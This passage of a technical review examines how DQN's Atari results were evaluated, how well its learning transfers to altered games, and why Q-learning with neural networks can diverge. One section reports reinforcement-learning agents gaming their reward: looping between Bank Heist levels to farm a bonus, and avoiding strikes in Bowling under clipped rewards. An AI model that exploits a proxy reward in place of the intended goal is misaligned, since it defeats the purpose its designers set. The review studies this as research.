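In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN's largest loss was 11%, on Asterix. When Machado and colleagues extended the test to 60 games, DQN scored lower than in earlier published results on only three (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). DQN had learned to respond to what was on the screen, so determinism does not undermine its scores the way it undermines HyperNEAT's.

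The 2015 study began each game with idle actions, which were a weaker safeguard. They change the starting point, but the rest of the game is still deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well. In Freeway the idle actions have no effect. Sticky actions have since become the norm. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), a study of smaller replay memories, uses them instead of idle starts and describes them as part of the conventional Atari settings.

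### One training run per game

Training starts from random weights and uses random actions and minibatches, so two runs of the same program on the same game can end with very different scores. Machado and colleagues point out that the original DQN results come from a single training run per game. The error bars in the 2015 chart show the spread over 30 plays of a game by one trained agent, not the variation between training runs.

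Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on each of 60 games, with sticky actions and 200 million emulator frames. On Freeway the five runs barely differed, averaging 33.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average was 1,486 on Seaquest, with a standard deviation of 741, and 2,867 on Asterix, with a standard deviation of 1,355. With variation like that, a second run in 2015 could have moved some games across the 75% line. H.E.R.O., Q\*bert and Ice Hockey were the lowest of the 29 games above it.

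Machado and colleagues also objected to how the 2015 study picked the agent to test. The study evaluated the agent at intervals during training and reported the best version, which hides any later collapse. Collapse is a real danger because a small change to the weights can send the agent into quite different parts of a game. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 games of training, so that instability lowers a method's reported score.

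Running more trials takes a lot of computing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They found that five runs or fewer had been common in the field since DQN. To see how so few runs affect published comparisons, they used Atari 100k, a benchmark that needs less computing because it gives an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the result a researcher with only those runs would have published.

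The published medians depended heavily on luck. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median of all 100 runs by 0.03 (3 percentage points of human-normalised score). By comparison, SPR's average advantage over a rival was 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating the median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers had assumed would be enough. Two separate sets of 100 SPR runs could still have medians that differed by 20%.

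Since few groups have the computing power for that many runs, the paper recommends ways to get more information from a few. One is to replace the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. This removes outliers like Breakout's, but unlike the median, the result still reflects the size of every score in the middle half.

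"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes the optimality gap, the average shortfall from human level, with scores above 100% counted as 100%. The gap for the 2013 table is 46%, and further gains on Breakout could not reduce it because DQN already scores above human level there.

Their other main recommendation is to report a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives a confidence interval.

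Agarwal and colleagues computed confidence intervals for scores on 55 Atari games, with five runs per game. The intervals for DQN and C51 overlapped substantially, although researchers regarded C51, a successor that predicts the whole distribution of returns, as much better. The DQN in this comparison used a newer optimiser, Adam, instead of RMSProp. Some of the progress credited to new algorithms may therefore have come from the newer optimiser or from chance.

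Researchers have adopted these recommendations. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the median, interquartile mean, mean and optimality gap with 95% intervals, from five runs of 200 million frames per game. It also averages scores over the last tenth of training instead of picking the best version of an agent. But the number of runs has not grown, and the main comparison covers only ten games.

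*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly saves computation by using five runs on Atari-5, a set of five games that earlier research found to predict performance on the full collection. Testing on so few games is reasonable for ranking similar agents, but it gives weaker evidence of general ability, which testing on dozens of games was meant to measure.

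### Which human?

The normalised scores also depend on how well the human tester played, because the tester's score counts as 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, regard the usual tester as a beginner. They collected world records for 58 Atari games and normalised them in the same way as an agent's scores. The median record was about 4,400% of the tester's level. In Video Pinball, where the 2015 agent had its best result, the tester scored about 17,700 points and the record is over 89 million.

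The table below compares the 2013 agent's scores with three human references, using the random scores from 2013 throughout. The first reference is the expert from the 2013 paper. The second is the tester scores that Toromanoff and colleagues credit to the 2015 study. The third is Toromanoff and colleagues' list of human records, which they had to extrapolate for Enduro and Pong.

| Game | Against the 2013 player | Against the later tester | Against the world record |
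|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 53% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Breakout | 560% | 569% | 19% |
| Enduro | 128% | 55% | 5% |
| Pong | 232% | 115% | 98% |
| Q\*bert | 10% | 13% | 0.07% |
| Seaquest | 6% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Space Invaders | 11% | 27% | 0.06% |
| Median | 53% | 27% | 0.4% |

The median falls by half when one moderately practised player replaces another as the human reference, although the agent has not changed. On Enduro, the agent goes from better than human to about half as good, because the later tester scored 860 points and the 2013 player scored 368. On Space Invaders, the change of player favours the agent, because the later tester scored 1,669 points and the earlier player scored 3,690. Part of the agent's apparent progress on Space Invaders between the two papers may therefore reflect a weaker human player.

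Papers still use different sets of human scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses 30.5 points for a human at Breakout, as do Toromanoff and colleagues. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses 27.9, and its Enduro figure is 740 instead of 860. These small differences can change a normalised score by a tenth or more even if the agent plays the same.

World records are a harsh standard because a record is the best game anyone has reported, often after several hours of continuous play, whereas an agent's score is an average. Toromanoff and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by removing the time limit and cutting a game off only if five minutes passed without reward. Under these rules they tested Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines DQN with six improvements. Its median score was 2.8% of the way from random play to the record, and it beat the record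 on three of 58 games. Rainbow's published median under the usual measure was about 200%.

Later agents score much higher, but how good they look still depends on whether they are compared with the tester or with human records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gathered the records for all 57 games in the common test set and concluded that agents were still far from superhuman. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some agents now average more than 10,000% of the tester's score but remain far below the records. Many researchers still call any score above the tester's superhuman, as *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) does.

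### Rules and settings

Small differences in the rules can matter almost as much as a new algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend: sticky actions, no signal when the player loses a life, and all 18 joystick actions available in every game. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. That drop of 1.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap they measured between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions.

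Time limits also make scores hard to compare. In easy games such as Enduro and Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows in proportion to the time allowed. The 2015 study stopped games after five minutes, while many later papers, including *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, allow 30, which gives about six times the score in these games.

Software faults can also distort the scores of strong agents. When the score in Asterix passes one million, the counter returns to zero and the emulator gives the agent a reward of minus one million. A nearly perfect player can therefore get a lower reported score than a weaker one.

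Some newer tests remove the time pressure. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that AtariBench, a benchmark of 20 games, pauses the game while the system under test decides what to do. AtariBench therefore does not test real-time reactions, and its results are not comparable with DQN's.

The choice of settings adds further uncertainty. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets, about half of them from tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as Atari. These algorithms learn only from recorded play, so the results do not apply directly to DQN, although several of the ten descend from Q-learning.

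Careful tuning often changed which algorithm ranked higher. On 49 control datasets, IQL ranked below BCQ with the published settings but above it after tuning. Different subsets of the test tasks gave conflicting rankings, even when the subsets were as large as the usual benchmarks. Omi and colleagues also found that the importance of the learning rate (the step size α) varied widely across datasets.

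DQN used one learning rate for all 49 games, so it probably fell some way short of its best on many of them. Mnih and colleagues thought a systematic hyperparameter search might have improved the results. Comparisons with newer methods are less reliable when the newer method was tuned more than DQN. Machado and colleagues recommend tuning on a few games and reporting results on the others, but they found that researchers often tuned on the full set, and sometimes separately for each game.

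### What a high score can leave out

A score is only a proxy for playing the game as its designers intended. In Bank Heist, the player drives between towns robbing banks. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent instead went back and forth between levels, collecting a bonus that reappears at each level change, until time ran out. It never reached a good score. They saw similar loops in Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

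Reward clipping can have the same effect, as in Bowling. Ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300 points, which clipping turns into 1. An agent with clipped rewards does better by knocking the pins down one at a time, so it learns to avoid strikes. To address this kind of problem, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* also measures progress towards the goals set out in each game's manual.

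An agent that plays well may still depend on details that a person would ignore. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by altering the console's memory to make games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opposing paddle stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. The paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball.

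They tested DQN and several later agents on 32 variations of 17 games without further training. The agents had learned on the original games, and other researchers had already trained and published most of them. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. They also recruited about 130 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it. On 13 of 15 games, people scored higher on the variation than on the original. IMPALA, a later agent with a larger network, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and DQN did worse than IMPALA.

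The experiment somewhat overstates the contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, and the people always played the variation last, after the most practice. But the drop across the wider set of 32 variations does not depend on that choice. A person who has learned to cross a road full of moving cars can also cross one where the cars have stopped, but an agent with a high score on the original game may not be able to.

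## What did the network learn from the pixels?

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues made the strong claim that their agents "must learn to detect objects on their own", whereas earlier linear agents received input that already separated many objects by colour. The evidence for and against this claim is indirect, because nobody can read objects directly off hundreds of thousands of weights. For example, an agent that fails when someone makes a game easier may have learned something other than the game.

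### Watching the value estimate

The network's highest action value is its estimate of the return from the current screen onwards. Plotting this value over a few seconds of play shows which events raise it and which lower it.

Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimate over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimate jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen, before the agent has fired. It peaks when the torpedo is about to hit, and drops back to roughly its earlier level once the enemy has disappeared. Accurate values would follow the same pattern, because an enemy within range makes a reward likely, discounting makes that reward worth most just before it arrives, and past rewards don't count. The network learned to associate this arrangement of pixels with a coming reward by training on the score alone, without labels for enemies or torpedoes.

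The 2015 study added plots of the value estimate for Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the estimate is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, with a small peak for each brick. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top of the wall, before the agent gets any of the extra rewards from breaking through. It passes 23 once the ball is through and can bounce along the top, clearing bricks without the agent's help.

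The Pong plot shows a separate value estimate for each action. While the ball is on its way to the agent's paddle, all the estimates are near 0.7, as expected when there is still time to correct a bad move. Once the agent has to move up to reach the ball, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point. After the agent returns the ball, the estimates climb towards 1 as the ball nears the opponent's edge.

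These plots cover a few moments that the researchers selected, and they cannot show which part of the picture changed the estimate. In Pong, a network that located the ball by watching the opponent's paddle could produce much the same curve. Highlighting the influential parts of the image may not reveal this either. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work on Pong agents trained with PPO, a later method that learns a policy directly. The highlighted regions included the ball and both paddles, but researchers found, only by altering the game, that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

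### A map of the hidden layer

The last hidden layer of the 2015 network turns each screen into 512 numbers. To see how the layer groups screens, the 2015 study used t-SNE, an algorithm that represents long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The map covered two hours of Space Invaders played by the agent and 30 minutes played by a person. The agent's points and the person's points formed similar, overlapping clusters.

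The study took the overlap as a sign that the network's representation also works for screens from someone else's play, and that the agent passes through situations much like a person's. The second reading weakens the first, because the more the person's screens resemble the agent's, the less they test generalisation. The grouping of screens by value is also partly automatic. Each action value is a weighted sum of those 512 numbers, so screens with nearly the same numbers must get nearly the same values. The map is consistent with a network that recognises aliens and shields, but doesn't prove that it does.

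### A linear network on the same pixels

A more direct way to find out whether the hidden layers mattered is to remove them. The 2015 study replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer and kept experience replay and the target network. Both versions trained for 10 million frames on five games, with three learning rates, and the study reported the best average score from regular tests during training. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, gives the scores:

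| Game | Linear network | Convolutional network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 317 | 106 |
| Enduro | 62 | 1,006 | 16 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 7,447 | 3.2 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 2,894 | 4.4 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 1,089 | 3.6 |

The linear layer gives every pixel its own weight for each action, so a bright pixel in one place adds the same amount to that action's estimate whatever the rest of the screen looks like. But a torpedo is valuable only if there is an enemy in front of it, and a sum over single pixels cannot represent that.

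Depth alone was not enough. Without replay and a target network, the convolutional network scored about the same as the linear one on Breakout and Space Invaders and worse on the other three games.

### Fixed features that came close

Raw pixels are a very poor input for a linear method, so the comparison favors the deep network. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) argued that the design of DQN's network already contains a good deal of knowledge about video games. To give the network a harder test, they built the same knowledge into fixed features, one piece at a time, and trained a linear agent on them with a variant of Sarsa.

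Liang and colleagues first gave a linear agent a property of convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. They started with Bellemare's features, which record the colours in each tile of the screen, and added B-PROS features, which record only the offset between two colours, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. After 5,000 games of Pong, a linear agent with these features won by 20 points to 15 on average. Earlier linear agents had lost nearly every point.

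The B-PROST set then adds information about movement, which DQN can detect because it receives four frames at once. The set pairs a colour on the current screen with one on the screen five frames earlier.

The last addition imitates small filters, which suit the small, flat-coloured shapes in Atari graphics. Blob-PROST merges neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a blob and records the position of the blob's centre. Its feature set has about 115 million possible features, though most never occur.

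The table gives average scores over 24 training runs of 200 million emulator frames on the nine games that Liang and colleagues used for tuning.

| Game | B-PROS (offsets) | B-PROST (plus movement) | Blob-PROST (plus blobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |
| Beam Rider | 1,687 | 1,809 | 1,902 |
| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| Enduro | 35 | 208 | 257 |
| Freeway | 23.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 |
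| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Q\*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Seaquest | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 |

Liang and colleagues compared Blob-PROST with the 2015 agent's published scores on all 49 games. The middle run of their 24 beat DQN on 21 games, and the best run beat it on 32. The middle run reached 75% of the human tester's score on 20 games and the best run on 34, compared with 29 for DQN. The middle run better reflects typical performance, so Blob-PROST was probably somewhat worse overall, as Liang and colleagues also conclude. But on an ordinary processor it made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, while DQN made about five.

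Much of DQN's lead over the earlier linear agents came from general assumptions about images and movement that its designers built into the network. Liang and colleagues suggest that the general form of the representation may matter more than the particular features the network learns for each game.

DQN's learning was still useful despite Blob-PROST's results. Blob-PROST received all 128 colours, while DQN received only brightness. Liang and colleagues also designed Blob-PROST's features for Atari, knowing that DQN had succeeded. Those features, based on pairs of blobs, miss some things. DQN scored several times higher on Breakout, Star Gunner and Atlantis, while Blob-PROST scored several times higher on Gravitar, Frostbite and Krull. Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN does well in shooting games, where it can predict where objects will be, and in games that require a view of the whole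 screen.

The last layer of a Q-network is linear, so deep networks can also be combined with linear methods. *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a hybrid, the Least Squares Deep Q-Network, which uses a deep network's features with the more stable linear methods.

### Changing the game

A network that has learned about balls, bricks and cars should cope when a game rearranges them. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues tested this with their own variations of Breakout. In one, the paddle sat a few pixels higher, and in another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen. They used A3C as the deep agent instead of DQN. A3C is a later DeepMind method that learns from several copies of a game at once. They compared it with their Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan.

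With no further training, A3C averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle and 9.6 with the wall. The Schema Network averaged 41.4 and 35.2, but it had the advantage of receiving a list of objects instead of an image. When Kansky and colleagues gave A3C similar information as extra image channels, its score rose to 11.1 with the raised paddle but fell to 8.0 with the wall, so better perception alone did not solve the problem.

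This is weak evidence about DQN. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, far fewer than the 2015 agent, and there is no score for it on standard Breakout, so the size of its drop is unknown.

DQN's design suggests why a small shift could hurt its performance. The convolutional filters detect a paddle wherever it is, but the next layer has a separate weight for each position in the filters' maps. If the paddle was never at a certain height during training, the weights for that height were never trained to respond to it. Blob-PROST's offsets avoid this problem because they don't depend on absolute position.

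Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN itself in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, using the alternative modes and difficulty settings that came with many Atari games. They trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames and then ran it, unchanged, on other versions. For comparison, they trained new agents on each of those versions for just as long. The table shows average scores over five training runs for five of the nine versions. The last column is the score from repeating the best single action.

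| Version | Trained on the default version | Trained on this version | One repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 68 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 | 193 |

The agent's learning transferred best in Breakout. In Space Invaders, the only change was that the shields moved, yet the agent scored a third of what a newly trained one did, and not much more than a player who repeats one action. In Freeway with heavier traffic, it did worse than that player.

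Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent on the other versions every 500,000 frames. In the heavier traffic its score rose and then fell, while its score on the default version kept improving. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network adapts to details of its training data that do not apply elsewhere.

Training DQN with two standard remedies from supervised learning, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a penalty on large weights, raised the transferred scores on all three altered versions of Freeway, in one case from 15.8 to 20.6, but lowered the score on Breakout. The benefit was clearer when the agent trained for another 50 million frames on the new version. In H.E.R.O., agents that started from the regularised weights reached 4,105 points, compared with 1,425 from random weights and 497 from ordinary DQN weights. In Space Invaders,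 even the ordinary weights gave a better start than random ones, with 926 points against 754. Some of what DQN had learned could therefore be reused, although its policy could not.

Some of these versions are harder than the default, so a lower score might reflect the difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested simplifications, such as the version of Freeway with stopped cars, and the agents' scores fell there as well. SCoBots, an agent that works with objects and their relations instead of pixels, lost the least, about 20%. But symbolic agents like this can learn shortcuts too. In Pong, some relied on the opponent's paddle, just as the pixel-based agents did. The training data is at least partly the cause, because when the paddle always moves with the ball, an agent has no reason to rely on one rather than the other.

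### How people learn the same games

The people in Blüml and colleagues' study had played for at most half an hour before playing the altered game, while the agents had trained for more than 900 hours of play, about 1,850 times as long. The participants were between 18 and 73 years old. The researchers avoided professional gamers because their general skill at video games could have made it hard to tell how well people adapt to a particular change.

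The ratio overstates how much faster people learn, because they bring knowledge from outside the game. An adult who opens Freeway for the first time already knows what a road is, that cars move along it, and that being hit is bad. Liang and colleagues point out that people design Atari games for other people, so the assumptions people use to get around in the world also help in the games. DQN starts from random weights and has to discover that a moving patch of pixels is a single thing. The study therefore measures prior experience and learning speed together. Separating them would require a game whose objects looked and behaved like nothing familiar.

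Prior knowledge also helps explain why people cope with altered games. Someone who knows why cars are dangerous can tell that a stopped car is less dangerous, whereas the agent has only learned to associate certain images with certain returns.

### Was it fair to expect transfer?

Researchers trained and scored DQN on the same fixed version of each game. Nothing in its loss rewards features that would help elsewhere. In Pong, watching the opponent's paddle is a good way to win, and no amount of extra training on the same game would reveal that it is a shortcut. By this argument, poor transfer is not a failure of Q-learning, which met the objective the researchers set.

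The argument holds for the scores, but less well for the 2015 paper's interpretation of them. Blüml and colleagues note that the paper described the problem as forming representations of the world and using them to "generalize past experience to new situations". DQN does this within a game, where it copes with new screens, including those that follow when the emulator randomly repeats an action. It does not do so reliably when the game itself changes, and a high score on the training version does not show whether it can. Farebrother and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning researchers often train and test on the same task, which in supervised learning would count as testing on the training data.

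Some newer agents do not learn their features from value targets alone. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) present MR.Q, which first trains part of its network to predict the reward, a compressed description of the next state, and whether the episode will end. A second part then learns values from the resulting features. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that these predictions are a richer signal than value targets, which keep shifting, and that they help to filter out irrelevant details. Using the same settings for all 118 tasks, MR.Q was competitive with specialised methods. DQN had also aimed for one learning method that could handle many tasks. These results do not show whether a trained MR.Q agent would cross a road where the cars had stopped.

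## Why can Q-learning with a neural network diverge, and did DQN?

A network can learn useful features only while its value estimates stay reasonable. Tabular Q-learning converges under known conditions, but the same update can drive a function approximator's estimates towards infinity. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their method lacked "any theoretical convergence guarantees" and reported no divergence in any of their experiments. In later tests on thousands of agents, the estimates never grew without limit, but they often rose far above the highest return possible in the game.

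### A loss that keeps changing

The targets change with the weights, so the loss function changes too. Mnih and colleagues therefore describe training as minimising a sequence of loss functions, one per iteration.

Q-learning's update is not, in general, gradient descent on any fixed loss function, as a table with two entries shows. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and there are no rewards. Q-learning then moves the first entry, v₁, in the direction γv₂ − v₁, and the second, v₂, in the direction γv₂ − v₂. Raising v₂ by 1 changes the update to v₁ by γ, but raising v₁ has no effect on the update to v₂. If both updates were slopes of a single function, these two effects would be equal, because they would be the same second derivative taken in either order. Here they are γ and 0, so no such function exists.

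Q-learning with a table converges because each Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a function approximator, the error may no longer shrink this way. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) points out that the estimates can then oscillate or diverge even when the data contain no noise.

### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a small example of divergence in 1997. It has the same two states and no rewards, but replaces the table with a linear approximator that has a single weight, w. The estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. Since every true value is zero, w = 0 makes both estimates correct.

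Start with w = 1, a step size α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, and update only the first state. Its estimate is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the TD error is 0.98 and w rises to 1.098. The second state's estimate depends on the same weight, so it rises too, from 2 to 2.196. The next target is therefore about 2.174, and the error has grown to 1.076. In general,

w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

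The factor in square brackets exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. Here it is 1.098, so w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates.

Updating the second state shrinks w, because its target, γ · 2w, is slightly smaller than its estimate, 2w. The effect is weak, and with these settings each such update multiplies w by only 0.996. If the program updated each state as an agent visited it, w would shrink to zero, because the agent would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second. If the program updates both states equally often, the two effects add up to (2γ − 1) − 4(1 − γ) = 6γ − 5, and w diverges for any γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, holding w steady takes more than 20 updates of the second state for every update of the first.

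This divergence comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them stops the divergence in the example. With a table instead of function approximation, raising the first state's estimate would leave the second's unchanged. If the targets were the actual returns, which are all zero, instead of bootstrapped estimates, w would shrink at every update. If the data came from the agent's own movement through the states, the second state would be updated often enough to bring w down.

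*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon was stable. TD-Gammon bootstrapped and used a neural network, but it learned on-policy, from games played by the policy it was evaluating. The survey adds that any two of the three ingredients are safe together. That is a good rule for linear approximators, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges even with on-policy data.

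DQN combines three features that together can make learning diverge. It estimates values with a neural network, computes its targets from its own estimates, and learns off-policy, as all Q-learning does. Experience replay makes it more off-policy, because the memory holds transitions from many past versions of the agent.

### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that an approximator richer than one weight for two states can also fail. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) describes a version of his example with seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of the remaining six states at random. Every reward is zero, and the agent picks each action half the time, whatever its estimates.

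The approximator has 14 weights for the 14 state-action pairs, and its features are linearly independent, so it can represent any set of values exactly, including the correct one, in which all are zero. Q-learning still diverges, although it would converge with a table, which would also have 14 adjustable numbers. Here the pairs share weights, so correcting one value changes others.

To prevent divergence, Baird proposed the residual gradient method, which follows the full gradient of the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This restores a fixed loss and guarantees convergence, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the method converges to a different solution. DQN kept the semi-gradient and its risk of divergence.

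### The smooth curves of 2013

Before training, Mnih and colleagues ran a random policy and saved a fixed set of the states it reached. They then tracked the agent's progress during training by averaging the network's highest action value in each of those states. The agent's scores jumped up and down from one test to the next, but this average rose smoothly in all seven games.

The curves are good evidence that the estimates did not grow without bound, but weaker evidence that they were accurate. Mnih and colleagues did not compare the estimates with the returns the agent went on to collect, and an average over many states can hide absurd values for a few of them. The saved states also came from random play, which rarely gets far into a game.

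### Testing 336 versions of DQN

In the most thorough test, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind (2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*) trained each of 336 DQN variants three times on each of 57 Atari games, more than 57,000 runs in total. Each run lasted about 20 million emulator frames, a tenth of the 2015 agent's training. The variants differed in how they computed the targets, how many real rewards the targets included, how large the network was, and how they drew transitions from the memory.

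With clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so any estimate above 100 must be wrong. Van Hasselt and colleagues called such estimates soft divergence and tracked the largest absolute estimate in each run.

No run produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, which was the test for unbounded divergence. Soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, in which the network being trained also supplies the targets. Runs that took their next-state values from a target network were the most stable. The table shows how often plain Q-learning diverged softly under different settings.

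| Setting | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| All plain Q-learning runs | 61% |
| Targets with 1 real reward | 94% |
| Targets with 10 real rewards | 21% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
| Weakest prioritisation | 52% |
| Strongest prioritisation | 77% |

The number of real rewards in the target made the largest difference. DQN's usual target contains one real reward. A ten-step target adds ten successive discounted rewards to an estimate multiplied by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so any error in the estimate affects the target less.

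Prioritised sampling draws transitions with large TD errors more often. This makes learning more off-policy, because the training data moves further from what the agent would meet in play. Soft divergence became more frequent as a result, as the theory of the triad suggests. A standard correction, which gives the over-sampled transitions smaller updates, reduced the rate of soft divergence by up to 10 percentage points.

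With plain Q-learning, larger networks diverged softly more often. Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a network with enough capacity could treat each state almost separately, as a table does. With Double DQN, which uses a different target, network size hardly mattered, and the rate of soft divergence stayed near 10%.

The estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable number, u, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These values appeared to diverge at first, then fell back to zero. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights has many more ways to tell two states apart, which may be why its estimates recover too.

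These results are compatible with what Mnih and colleagues reported. One of the four network sizes in the 2018 study has the same layers as the 2013 network, and the 2013 agent used plain Q-learning with one-step targets, the combination with the 94% rate. Its estimates may well have passed 100 at some point without anyone noticing, since a short spike in a few states would barely show in an average over a fixed set. But the 94% figure is not an estimate of what happened in 2013, because it includes runs with prioritised sampling and other network sizes, and the 2018 agents used a different optimiser and updated the network a quarter as often.

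### Do inflated values spoil the play?

An agent needs only the ranking of its actions, so a network that overstates every value by the same amount would play just as well. Van Hasselt and colleagues found some plain Q-learning settings that scored reasonably well with typical maximum estimates around 1,000. But settings with unrealistic values generally scored worse, and those that combined one-step targets with very high estimates scored poorly.

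This is a correlation across settings, and some of it may have another cause. Ten-step targets propagate a reward back over ten actions at once, so they could raise scores even without improving stability. Larger networks gave the best scores but also, with plain Q-learning, the most soft divergence, so higher scores don't always come with more stability. The best single setting after 20 million frames combined plain Q-learning with ten-step targets, one of the larger networks and uniform sampling. An agent could evidently do well without a separate network to compute its targets once those targets relied less on the network's own estimates.

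### When does an update shrink the errors?

The 2018 experiments show which settings are risky, but they do not give a rule for predicting when a particular network will diverge. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, looked for one by working out how a single update changes every action value. For a small step size, the result is approximately

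Q_new = Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

Here Q lists the estimates for all state-action pairs, and TQ lists their Bellman targets, so TQ − Q contains the TD errors. D records how often each pair appears in the replay memory. K is a square matrix that records how far an update for one pair moves the estimate for every other pair. The triad's function approximation appears in K, its off-policy data in D, and its bootstrapping in TQ.

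With a table, K is the identity matrix, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. In a network, screens that look alike activate many of the same filters and hidden units, so the off-diagonal entries of K can be large.

Learning can't diverge if the update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different sets of estimates closer together. Repeating a contraction leads to the same answer from any starting point. Achiam and colleagues proved that, for a fixed K, the update is a contraction if it meets two conditions. The step size must be small enough that no estimate overshoots its target. For each pair, the combined influence of updates to all the other pairs must also be at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the influence of its own updates, with each pair's updates weighted by how often that pair occurs.

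At γ = 0.99 that fraction is 1/199, or about 0.5%. The two-state example far exceeds it, because for the same TD error, an update to the second state moves the first state's estimate twice as far as an update to the first state itself does.

Achiam and colleagues call the second condition extremely restrictive, and no useful network is likely to meet it, since the reason for using a network is to generalise between similar screens. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it does not mean that training will diverge. The analysis also leaves out the target network, and is more useful as a guide to how training can go wrong. A large step size can make the estimates overshoot or invalidate the approximation. Strong generalisation can raise the estimates of state-action pairs that the agent has not tried, and there is no data on those pairs to correct them. Bootstrapping then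 carries the inflated estimates into the targets of pairs that the agent has tried, and generalisation raises the untried pairs again.

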